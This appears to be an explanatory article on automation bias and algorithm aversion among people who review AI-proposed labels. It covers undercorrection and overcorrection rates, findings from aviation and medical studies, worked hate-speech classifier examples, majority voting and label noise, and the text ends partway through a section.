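# Automation Bias and Algorithm Aversion in Human Review of AI-Generated Labels

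## What are automation bias and algorithm aversion?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, when available evidence shows it to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic output that is right, or more accurate than the alternative. The term originally referred to people doing this after seeing the algorithm err. Both tendencies affect the datasets that developers use to train and test machine-learning models, because models now propose many of the labels and people check them. Pre-annotation means showing annotators a proposed label to confirm or correct instead of a blank form. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) notes that pre-annotation is attractive because it can reduce weeks of work to days.

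At a social media company, a classifier (a model that sorts items into classes) might label a post "hate speech" and send it to a reviewer, who must confirm or change the label. The post's author quotes an insult that a stranger shouted at him on a bus and asks whether anyone else has had trouble on that route. If the company's guidelines exempt people who quote abuse in order to report it, the label is wrong, and a reviewer who confirms it records a wrong label. The reviewer may make the opposite mistake with the next post. The classifier correctly labels a veiled threat as hate speech, but the reviewer, who has just seen it mislabel the bus post, changes the label.

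Each reviewed item falls into one of four cells.

| | Model label is right | Model label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Undercorrection |
| **Reviewer changes it** | Overcorrection | Correct change |

Two rates follow from the table, and Beck and colleagues define them in the same way:

- undercorrection rate: u = wrong model labels accepted ÷ all wrong model labels
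- overcorrection rate: o = right model labels changed ÷ all right model labels

The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to forget when the model is good. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts and gets 900 right. A reviewer accepts 40 of the 100 wrong labels and changes 45 of the 900 right ones. The undercorrection rate u is then 40% and the overcorrection rate o is 5%, even though the reviewer made more overcorrections than undercorrections. Calculating either rate also requires gold labels, the labels that a team treats as correct, to determine which model labels were wrong. If a task has more than two classes, a reviewer can replace a wrong label with another wrong one, so a "correct change" guarantees a correct label only when there are two classes.

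### Automation bias: from the cockpit to the label queue

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation, where psychologists wanted to know how crews were affected by computers that had begun to calculate routes, diagnose faults and recommend actions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them complied, compared with a quarter who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported such errors among both professional pilots and students, and noted that nuclear plants and medical diagnosis were being automated in the same way. Later work repeats the definition in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998),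 a study of pilots, which describes errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

That definition covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated prompt, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence from other sources. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports examples of both from outside aviation. In the study, 120 medical students prescribed drugs using simulated software that warned of possible mistakes. The study counted accepting a false warning as a commission error and missing a real prescribing error as an omission error. In the simplest scenarios, incorrect support raised omission errors by 33.3% compared with no support. The comparison is needed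 because people also miss errors when they work unaided, so only the increase over that baseline can be attributed to the software.

In the label queue, confirming "hate speech" on the bus post is an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to see. If the classifier misses a post that spells a slur with numerals, the post never enters the queue and goes into the dataset as "not hate speech" by default, without anyone examining it. It belongs in the undercorrection cell, but a team that computes u from reviewed items alone leaves it out and gets too low a figure for the whole dataset. The pilot had an altimeter in view, but nobody had this post on screen, so the lapse lies with whoever decided that unflagged posts need no review. A closer match to the pilot is an annotator who reads a document in which software has highlighted people's names and misses a name that isn't highlighted.

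Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that contradicted the machine. They call the bias weak when the person never consults that evidence, and strong when the person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. A reviewer who confirms the bus label after reading only the insult shows the weak form. A reviewer who reads the whole post, sees that it is a complaint, and confirms the label anyway because the system must be right shows the strong form. On their account, the same click would not be automation bias if the software had displayed only the insult, or if the employer had set a workload that no one could reasonably meet.

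The term "complacency" overlaps with "automation bias". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) ties complacency to situations in which several tasks compete for an operator's attention, while Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the two terms interchangeably. Reviewing labels is usually a single task, so "automation bias" is the better term for it.

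### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In human-factors research, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the opposite error, the neglect of useful automation, "disuse". The term "algorithm aversion" comes from separate research on forecasting, where psychologists had known for decades that simple statistical formulas tend to beat expert judgement and that experts tend not to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this reluctance and proposed that it arises because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Their participants forecast real outcomes, such as the success of business-school applicants, and those who had seen a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to stake their bonus on it.

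Those experiments measured a single choice. In the first study, for instance, participants decided whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their pay for all ten upcoming rounds. The nearest equivalent in labelling is an annotator switching the suggestions off. Overruling one suggestion while leaving the rest in place is a different act, so reading the 2015 result as a prediction about o requires an extra assumption. Later authors use the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use it to mean rejecting algorithmic recommendations in favour of one's own judgement, with or without an earlier disappointment.

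Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. In its control conditions, where participants had seen no errors, they chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues then ran experiments of their own, in which people made an estimate, received advice and could revise. The outcome was the weight on advice:

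weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds (the actual weight was 164), but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those told it came from other people. Giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person is called algorithm appreciation.

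Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion can both be real, because the experiments compare different things. Appreciation experiments compare an algorithm with another adviser, while aversion experiments compare it with a human forecaster (often the participant) after participants have seen the algorithm make errors. Appreciation is also different from automation bias. The advice about the photograph was nearly perfect, so participants who gave it more weight did better.

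### Behaviour and its causes

The table records what reviewers did. Calling that behaviour automation bias or algorithm aversion adds a claim about why they did it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can count. Trust and reliance did not match even in the founding research. In a simulated flight task that Skitka described to NASA in *Automation*, students estimated that their automated monitor was about 81% reliable, when it was really 94%, but still followed most of its wrong prompts.

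A reviewer may confirm the label on the bus post because she trusts the classifier, or because she is in a hurry. She may also find the guidelines unclear, and might have chosen "hate speech" even without seeing the classifier's label. Another possible cause is anchoring, the pull of a first suggested answer on a later judgement, whatever the source of the suggestion. Survey researchers met a form of this problem long before AI, when checkers reviewed codes already assigned to survey answers, and Beck and colleagues take their theory of pre-annotation from that work. To separate anchoring from automation bias, an experiment needs a second group that sees the same suggestions under a colleague's name, because either effect could make labels drift towards the model's suggestions.

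Wrong overrides also have more than one cause. Reviewers may distrust the machine, but people discount advice from other humans too. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people moved only 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, when moving about halfway would generally have served them better. So a reviewer who changes a correct label may distrust the classifier or overrate her own judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) treats overconfidence of this kind as an obstacle to using AI well, and measures it by asking participants how many answers they got right and subtracting the true number.

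Knowing what the reviewer thought beforehand removes part of the ambiguity. If she first gives a blind label, one made without sight of the model label, then cases in which exactly one of the two is right fall into four groups, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out:

| | She keeps her answer | She switches to the model's |
|---|---|---|
| **She was right, the model wrong** | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
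| **She was wrong, the model right** | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

The share of correct outcomes in each row gives two scores, one for rejecting bad advice and one for accepting good advice. These scores exclude cases in which the reviewer and the model independently made the same mistake, whereas u includes them. But ordinary pre-annotation doesn't collect the blind label, so a team that has only the model labels, the reviewed labels and a gold standard can compute u and o but can say little about what causes them.

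The two rates are also not opposite ends of one scale. Kahn and colleagues argue that a person with strong automation bias cannot also have strong algorithm aversion, though a person without automation bias need not be averse. This may be true of attitudes, but it isn't true of error rates. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin has a u and an o of 50% each, without having any attitude to the machine.

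### When accepting a wrong label is reasonable

Even a high u need not be a sign of bias, because checking a label can take more time than it saves. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 posts in 100, a thorough check takes one minute and always finds the error, and each wrong label adds ten minutes of work later. Checking a post then takes one minute and saves an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes. A reviewer who confirms every label without checking has a u of 100% but saves time overall, though a project in that position has no reason to pay for review. If a wrong label adds an hour of work instead, a check saves three minutes on average and is worth making. The sensible choice also depends on whose time is used. An annotator paid per label loses the minute spent checking but doesn't have to do the later work, so skipping the check may make sense for her even when it creates more work for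 the project.

Most studies judge reviewers by appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes clear that this standard requires both, so a reviewer cannot meet it by always trusting the AI or always distrusting it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think this is the wrong test because it can produce contradictory diagnoses. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet in several experiments, most of the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as relying on it too much.

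They propose to define reliance as the probability that the person goes with the model when the two disagree. The right amount of reliance is what a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose. Suppose a reviewer and a two-class classifier disagree on 100 posts, the classifier is right on 70, and nothing in the posts shows which 70. The best policy is to side with the classifier every time, which produces 30 errors and a u of 100%. If the reviewer instead sides with it on a random 70 of the 100, u falls to 70%, which would count as an improvement if u were the only measure. But o rises from 0 to 30%, and the expected number of errors rises to 42.

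Guo and colleagues would attribute her extra errors to relying too little on the model. If the posts had contained clues to the classifier's mistakes and she had missed them, the resulting errors would count separately, as discrimination loss. The distinction matters in practice because telling reviewers how accurate the model is may fix the first problem but does little for the second.

### Where people meet model output

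Review is one stage in a longer process. The details vary between projects, but the usual order is this.

| Stage | What happens | Do people see model output? |
|---|---|---|
| Model label | The model assigns a class to each item, often with a confidence score | No |
| Routing | A rule sends some items to reviewers and lets the others keep their model label | No |
| Human review | A reviewer accepts or changes the model label, which yields the reviewed label | Yes |
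| Adjudication | Another person settles disputed or doubtful items | Often, depending on the interface |
| Training set | The finished labels train the next model | Only through the labels they reviewed |
| Test set | The finished labels serve as the standard for scoring models | Only through the labels they reviewed |

Errors of commission occur during human review and sometimes again during adjudication. Errors of omission mostly occur at routing, where a rule decides which items nobody will review. Adjudication offers less protection than it seems to because it usually starts from a disagreement, and two reviewers who accepted the same wrong suggestion do not disagree. For the same reason, Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators may overstate label quality when they all saw the same pre-annotations.

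The last two stages create a feedback loop, because reviewed labels are used to train later models, whose suggestions are then shown to later reviewers. Reviewed labels in the test set also serve as the correct answers, so a model may be scored as correct for repeating a mistake that its own suggestion introduced.

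## How does each bias change the errors in a labelled dataset?

The number of wrong labels that reach the training and test sets depends on three rates: the model's own error rate and the reviewer's u and o. In a task with two classes, let e be the share of model labels that are wrong before review. Undercorrections then make up a share e·u of all items, and overcorrections a share (1 − e)·o. Adding the two gives the error rate after review:

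reviewed error rate = e·u + (1 − e)·o

Review improves on the model only if this total is smaller than e. Rearranging that condition gives the highest overcorrection rate a project can afford:

o < e(1 − u) ÷ (1 − e)

In words, the reviewer has to repair more labels than she spoils.

The rate at which reviewers accept the model's labels cannot replace u and o. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Every final decision is correct if they override only the wrong recommendations, but only a third are correct if they override only right ones.

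### Why a better model leaves less room for overriding

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of wrong labels, so u is 0.2. If the model is wrong on 20% of items, she can wrongly change up to 20% of its right labels before review adds more errors than it removes. This limit falls to 4.2% if the model is wrong on 5% of items, and to 0.8% if it is wrong on 1%, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right labels that she could change by mistake.

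A reviewer whose habits stay the same can therefore remove errors when the model is poor and add them when it is good. With a u of 0.2 and an o of 0.1, she cuts a 20% error rate to 12% but raises a 5% error rate to 10.5%. Improving the model further barely helps, because the reviewed error rate approaches o as e approaches zero. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) notes that in the limiting case, where every recommendation is correct, any override makes the decisions worse. In practice, habits may well change with the model. The paper also cites research in which people relied too much on very reliable automation and too little on less reliable automation, so a better model may lower o while raising u.

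Medical studies show how much the balance between the two rates matters. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final decision. The rates below are calculated from the counts they published for three of the seven studies.

| Study | e | u | o | Highest affordable o | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy after review |
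|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 34% | 20% | 16% | 80% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 14% | 11% | 25% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 27% | 58% | 5% | 16% | 73% | 80% |

The endoscopists accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers but still did better than the AI, because they rarely changed a right answer. The radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the wrong answers but changed enough right ones to do worse than the AI. Clinicians did better than the AI in three of the seven studies.

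Campagner and colleagues suggest that the other four fell into a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee counts suggest a different explanation. The radiologists wrongly overrode the AI 249 times, and in 238 of those cases they were keeping their own first answer. Annotators who see the model's label before forming a view have no first answer to keep, so their rate of wrong overrides, o, could be lower.

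### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are truly hate speech. A classifier finds 80 of the 100 (a sensitivity of 80%) and correctly clears 95% of the other 900 (a specificity of 95%). It misses 20 posts and wrongly flags 45, so it makes 65 errors and marks 125 posts positive. A trusting reviewer (u = 0.6, o = 0.01) and a sceptical reviewer (u = 0.2, o = 0.10) each check all 1,000 posts.

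| | Model alone | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors that remain | 65 | 39 | 13 |
| New errors from overrides | 0 | 9 | 94 |
| **Total errors** | **65** | **48** | **107** |
| Posts marked positive | 125 | 123 | 183 |
| Truly positive posts among them | 80 | 87 | 88 |

The sceptical reviewer corrects twice as many of the classifier's errors as the trusting one, but ends with more than twice as many errors overall. The classifier labelled 935 posts correctly, and by changing a tenth of those labels she adds more errors than she removes by correcting most of its 65 mistakes. At this error rate, her o would have to be at most 5.6% for her to add no more errors than she removes.

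Her overrides also distort the balance between the classes. Most of the AI's correct labels are negative, so most of her mistaken changes relabel a harmless post as hate speech. The two datasets contain almost the same number of true positives, but these make up 71% of the positive labels in the trusting reviewer's dataset and 48% in hers. Estimates of how common hate speech is would be 12% from the trusting reviewer's labels and 18% from hers, when the true figure is 10%.

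The result depends heavily on which posts people review, because e in the formula is the error rate among those posts. Suppose only the 125 flagged posts go to review. The classifier is wrong on 36% of them, so the sceptical reviewer can now change up to 45% of the right labels without adding more errors than she removes. The final dataset has 37 errors with her and 48 with the trusting reviewer. Both totals include the 20 posts that the classifier missed and nobody reviewed.

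### What a majority vote removes

Projects often give each item to several reviewers and keep the majority label. If each of three reviewers makes a particular mistake with probability q, independently of the others, at least two make it with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is smaller than q if q is below one half and larger than q if it is above.

With three trusting reviewers, majority voting removes nearly all of the 9 mistaken overrides. But each reviewer accepts a wrong label 60% of the time, so a majority accepts it 65% of the time, and the number of surviving model errors rises from 39 to 42. With three sceptical reviewers, voting reduces surviving model errors from 13 to 7 and mistaken overrides from 94 to 26.

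| Reviewers per post | Errors with trusting reviewers | Errors with sceptical reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 107 |
| 3 | 42 | 33 |
| 5 | 44 | 12 |

The order has reversed, so the trusting panel now has more errors than the sceptical one, and adding reviewers widens the gap. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) states the theorem for voters who choose between two options, judge independently and are each right more than half the time. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a correct majority rises towards 1. On wrong model labels the trusting reviewers are right less than half the time, so the probability falls towards 0 instead. A very large trusting panel would reproduce all 65 of the classifier's errors, whereas a very large sceptical one would have almost none.

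The sceptical panel's advantage depends on its members overriding different items. Suppose instead that their mistakes cluster on 140 hard posts among the 935 that the classifier got right. Each reviewer changes 60% of the labels on those hard posts but only about 1% of the other correct ones, so her overall o is still 10% and she still leaves 107 errors when she works alone. A panel of three now leaves about 98 errors, compared with 33 when the overrides were scattered, because most reviewers make the same mistake on the same hard posts. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows more generally that positively correlated voters keep an error rate above zero however many of them vote.

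This kind of clustering does occur. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The suggested figure for a BlackBerry table was right, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. A majority vote of three such reviewers, judging independently, would reject the right figure 89% of the time. Detection of wrong suggestions also varied, with participants catching 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the task's definitions. By the formula above, a majority of three would catch 91% of the misspelled numbers and 23% of the definitional errors.

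Karge's paper also gives a way to calculate how often panel members can copy a shared source before the jury theorem's guarantee fails. In its model, each voter follows an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. A classifier's label shown to every reviewer acts as the opinion leader. If reviewers would be right 80% of the time on their own, the guarantee holds only while each of them copies the classifier on fewer than 37.5% of items. Above that rate, a wrong label gets more than half of the votes on average.

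### Why the errors follow a pattern

When reviewers accept a model's wrong labels, the resulting errors are systematic because they follow the model's tendencies. A classifier that reacts to insults and ignores their context will flag a bus passenger who quotes abuse they heard, and will also flag the next person who reports something similar. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), the model's most common mistake was to label unrelated tweets as comments on the topic, probably because "comment" was the largest class in its training data. The annotators corrected many of these errors, but the ones they missed would have skewed the dataset towards "comment".

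Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether the mistakes of a particular parser, a program that marks the grammatical structure of sentences, survive human review. For each of 360 sentences, one trained student marked the structure from scratch and another reviewed it. Two more students, the correctors, each corrected the output of a different parser. A fifth student acted as judge and ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing where they came from. When a corrector had approved an answer that only one parser gave, and the from-scratch version differed, the judges preferred the from-scratch version in 74–85% of cases. When both parsers had given the approved answer, the preference fell to 52–58%. The correctors had therefore let through mistakes peculiar to the parser whose output they were correcting. Where the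 parsers agreed, many of the differences from the from-scratch version may have been defensible alternatives.

Some mistaken overrides come from slips, tiredness or passing suspicion, and these fall on more or less arbitrary items. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors tended to be random without pre-annotation and more systematic with it. But mistaken overrides can also come from shared beliefs. If a whole team thinks that quoting a slur is always a violation, its members will override the same correct labels in the same direction. The BlackBerry table is an example, since a common gap in knowledge led most participants to the same wrong conclusion.

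### Why agreement overstates quality

Teams without gold labels often use agreement between reviewers instead, assuming that two people working separately will seldom make the same mistake. That assumption fails when both have seen the same model label.

In the worked example, two trusting reviewers agree on 95% of posts. A team that assumed their mistakes were independent would estimate that each reviewer makes about 26 errors in 1,000 posts, when the true number is 48. The two reviewers record the same wrong label on about 23 of those posts, compared with about 2 if they had the same error rate but made independent mistakes.

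Two sceptical reviewers agree on only 81% of posts. For them, the same inference gives 106 errors each, almost exactly the true figure of 107. The distortion comes from the gap between u and o. Reviewers' errors coincide more often as they become more likely to err when the model is wrong than when it is right. A team that chose its panel by agreement would pick the trusting reviewers, even though a majority vote of three sceptical ones produces fewer errors. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which subtract the agreement expected by chance, do not solve the problem, because they calculate chance agreement from how often each reviewer uses each class, without adjusting for the suggestion the reviewers share.

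Berzak and colleagues call such matches "spurious agreement". They cite an early study in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of grammatical tags when working from scratch and on 96.5% when correcting a program's output. Some of such an increase may be genuine. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) found in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* that suggestions from a highly accurate parser made annotations more consistent without making them worse. A team cannot tell genuine agreement from spurious agreement by the agreement rate alone, so it needs blind labels or a trusted standard for comparison.

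### Random, class-dependent and item-dependent noise

Researchers call wrong labels "label noise" and classify it by what the chance of an error depends on.

- **Random noise:** every label has the same chance of being wrong.
- **Class-dependent noise:** the chance depends on the item's true class.
- **Item-dependent noise:** the chance depends on the item itself, so two items of the same class can carry different risks.

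Some authors use the names "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random", but disagree about what the last two cover. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) classifies item-dependent noise as "noisy not at random". Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, classifies it as "noisy at random" and reserves "noisy not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses.

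In the worked example, the trusting reviewer's dataset has class-dependent noise. About 13% of the true hate speech is mislabelled, compared with 4% of the harmless posts, because the classifier missed hate speech more often than it wrongly flagged harmless posts, and the reviewer let most of its mistakes stand. The sceptical reviewer's dataset has far more errors, but they are spread more evenly, affecting 12% of the hate speech and 10.5% of the harmless posts. If her overrides are scattered, most of her errors resemble random noise. If the two reviewers split the queue, a post's chance of being mislabelled also depends on who checked it, which *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) calls labeler-dependent noise.

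Class averages can still hide the worst errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 90% of the posts that quote abuse in order to report it. A trusting reviewer accepts 60% of those flags, so about 54% of these posts end up with the wrong label, even though the dataset's overall error rate is under 5%. Diochnos warns that labels produced by a previously trained model can be wrong more than half the time in some regions of the data. Collecting more posts through the same queue would not help, because most new posts of this kind would get the same wrong label, and a model trained on them would tend to learn it.

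## Why do people accept automated labels that are wrong?

A reviewer who confirms the label "hate speech" on the bus post may have skipped reading it to save effort. She may have read it but assumed that the classifier was more likely to be right than she was. She may have stopped looking closely after hundreds of correct labels, or decided that working out who is speaking in the post would take too long. Researchers have defended each of these explanations, which lead to different predictions about which wrong labels reviewers will accept.

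The effort explanation comes from research on pilots and rests on the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people do as little thinking as a decision seems to need. Reviewers use the suggested label instead of reading the item. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that people can do this without believing the machine is superior.

The belief that automated aids outperform humans is central to the authority explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human aid. Participants trusted the automated aid more after learning why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

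Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) put more weight on attention. An operator who has watched a system work well turns to other things and notices fewer of its failures than someone doing the job by hand. They too trace the problem to excessive trust, but in their account the trust stops people from looking at the evidence.

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies in which people made these errors even with no other task to attend to, for instance while reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They emphasise "verification complexity", which is how hard it is to check whether an automated answer is right. As Romeo and Conti summarise the argument, harder checks overload people, who then trust the system more than they should.

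| Explanation | What the reviewer does | Where wrong labels should survive most often |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Uses the suggestion in place of reading the item | Wherever the suggestion offers a complete answer |
| Authority | Reads the item but ranks the machine above her own view | Among people who think highly of AI, even with contrary evidence in plain sight |
| Withdrawn attention | Checks less as correct labels accumulate | With the most accurate models, and after long runs of correct labels |
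| Cost of checking | Checks what is easy to check and accepts the rest | On items that need slow reading, a search or specialist knowledge |

### The simulated flight task

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment of this design, in which eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker.

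Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. Both were on the screen throughout.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
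|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| **All 100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

(Subtracting the first two rows from the total gives the unaided figure in the third.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

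The abstract of the 1999 paper says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the result as a warning about modern cockpits. The figures that Skitka gave NASA show this only for the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on those events but about eleven more where it worked, so they did better overall. Automation bias can therefore be strong in a group that benefits from the automation.

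Students with the aid followed the moving target no better than those without it, found the task just as difficult, and said they tried just as hard. These results fit poorly with the idea that students sensibly saved effort for other work.

The questionnaires give some support to the authority explanation. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt they could hand it responsibility for the gauges and the map. But they answered after the flights, so some may have inferred their trust from what they had just done. Skitka's account of a third question contradicts itself. In her table, students who thought the aid erred more often made fewer errors themselves, but she writes in the text that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest.

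### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who followed a wrong instruction from the computer may not have looked at the gauge (weak automation bias), or may have looked at it and believed the computer anyway (strong automation bias). Skitka tried to separate these two cases by giving people both pieces of evidence at once.

She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. When the two sources differed in reliability, the students mostly followed the more reliable one. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar experiments about a car and a nuclear plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

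Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to check other sources. That is a reasonable reading, but the averages hide some variation. In the engine experiment, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Stating percentages for an imaginary emergency is also very different from responding to a live alarm.

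Another possible cause is a preference for action. In the car and nuclear experiments, participants tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act. In the nuclear experiment, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges called for one. The monitor in the flight task usually prompted students to press something, so this preference may explain part of its influence. That part may not carry over to label review, where accepting a suggestion is usually easier than changing it.

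In the study of medical students and prescribing software, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% in the simplest scenarios, compared with no software. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, one reason was that the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

Other experiments recorded people's own judgements before showing them the AI's answer, which makes the strong form easier to see. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment for a contrary AI recommendation. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of all the estimates, as strong automation bias. The 7% is not comparable with u, because u's denominator contains only the AI's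 wrong answers. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it made them more severe.

Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in a game about trusting strangers. Participants studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when told that an AI advised it. The same advice had no significant effect when participants were told it came from a human expert. This is good evidence for the authority explanation, because participants had already considered the evidence that contradicted the advice. But they could not check what a stranger would do, whereas a reviewer can reread the post.

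Attitudes to AI seem to matter too. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Participants received guidance that was attributed either to people or to AI and was correct only half the time. In the AI guidance group, those who viewed AI more favourably were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in people made no such difference in the human guidance group. Participants already held these attitudes, so something else about them could explain the result.

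### When checking costs too much

The belief that computers are superior may matter most when contrary evidence is easy to see. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early experiments by Skitka's group, where participants had all the relevant data in front of them, this belief strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The link was weak in the flight simulations, where participants had to look for the evidence. The researchers proposed that attention and effort matter more as information becomes harder to get.

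In a label queue, the evidence is usually on the screen, but interpreting it takes effort. To check the bus post, a reviewer has to recognise the quotation and remember the exemption. Jovchevski and colleagues count contrary evidence as accessible if a person with the expertise appropriate to the role could recognise the contradiction with their best mental effort. A reviewer who was never told about the exemption doesn't meet that condition, so her error is not automation bias.

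Several experiments in Romeo and Conti's review bear on the cost of checking:

- Kupfer and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people an AI dashboard for choosing job candidates. Those who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. A dashboard that condensed the analysis into a single matching score led people to check less, although their decisions were not measurably worse.
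- Cao and colleagues (2023) varied how long people had to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion. Less time strengthened the suggestion's pull, though less so in a spatial reasoning task than in one that involved estimating counts.
- Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to solve mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, which the researchers described in terms of costs and benefits. An explanation that is easy to use is worth more when the task is hard.
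- Cecil and colleagues (2024) studied personnel selection with 1,403 people and found that complex explanations added to the mental load and made the information harder to process.

On this evidence, extra information helps people catch errors if it makes checking easier, but can hinder them if it gives them more to read. It may also help them confirm a label without helping them find evidence against it. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, warns that researchers may prioritize the information AI highlights in an article over the rest of the text. In the bus post, highlighting the insult lets a reviewer quickly confirm "hate speech", but the reviewer still has to find the sentence that shows the insult is a quotation.

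### Why a reliable system can hide more of its errors

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Suppose a reviewer properly checks a share k of the labels, detects a share d of the wrong labels that she checks, and accepts everything else. Her undercorrection rate is then:

u = 1 − k·d

Suppose a reviewer detects 90% of the wrong labels she checks. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of posts, she finds mistakes often and checks 80% of the labels. If it is wrong on 2%, she gets bored and checks only 20%.

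| | Less accurate classifier | More accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels per 1,000 posts | 200 | 20 |
| Share of labels checked | 80% | 20% |
| Undercorrection rate (u) | 28% | 82% |
| Wrong labels that survive | 56 | about 16 |
| Errors she notices per 1,000 posts | 144 | about 4 |

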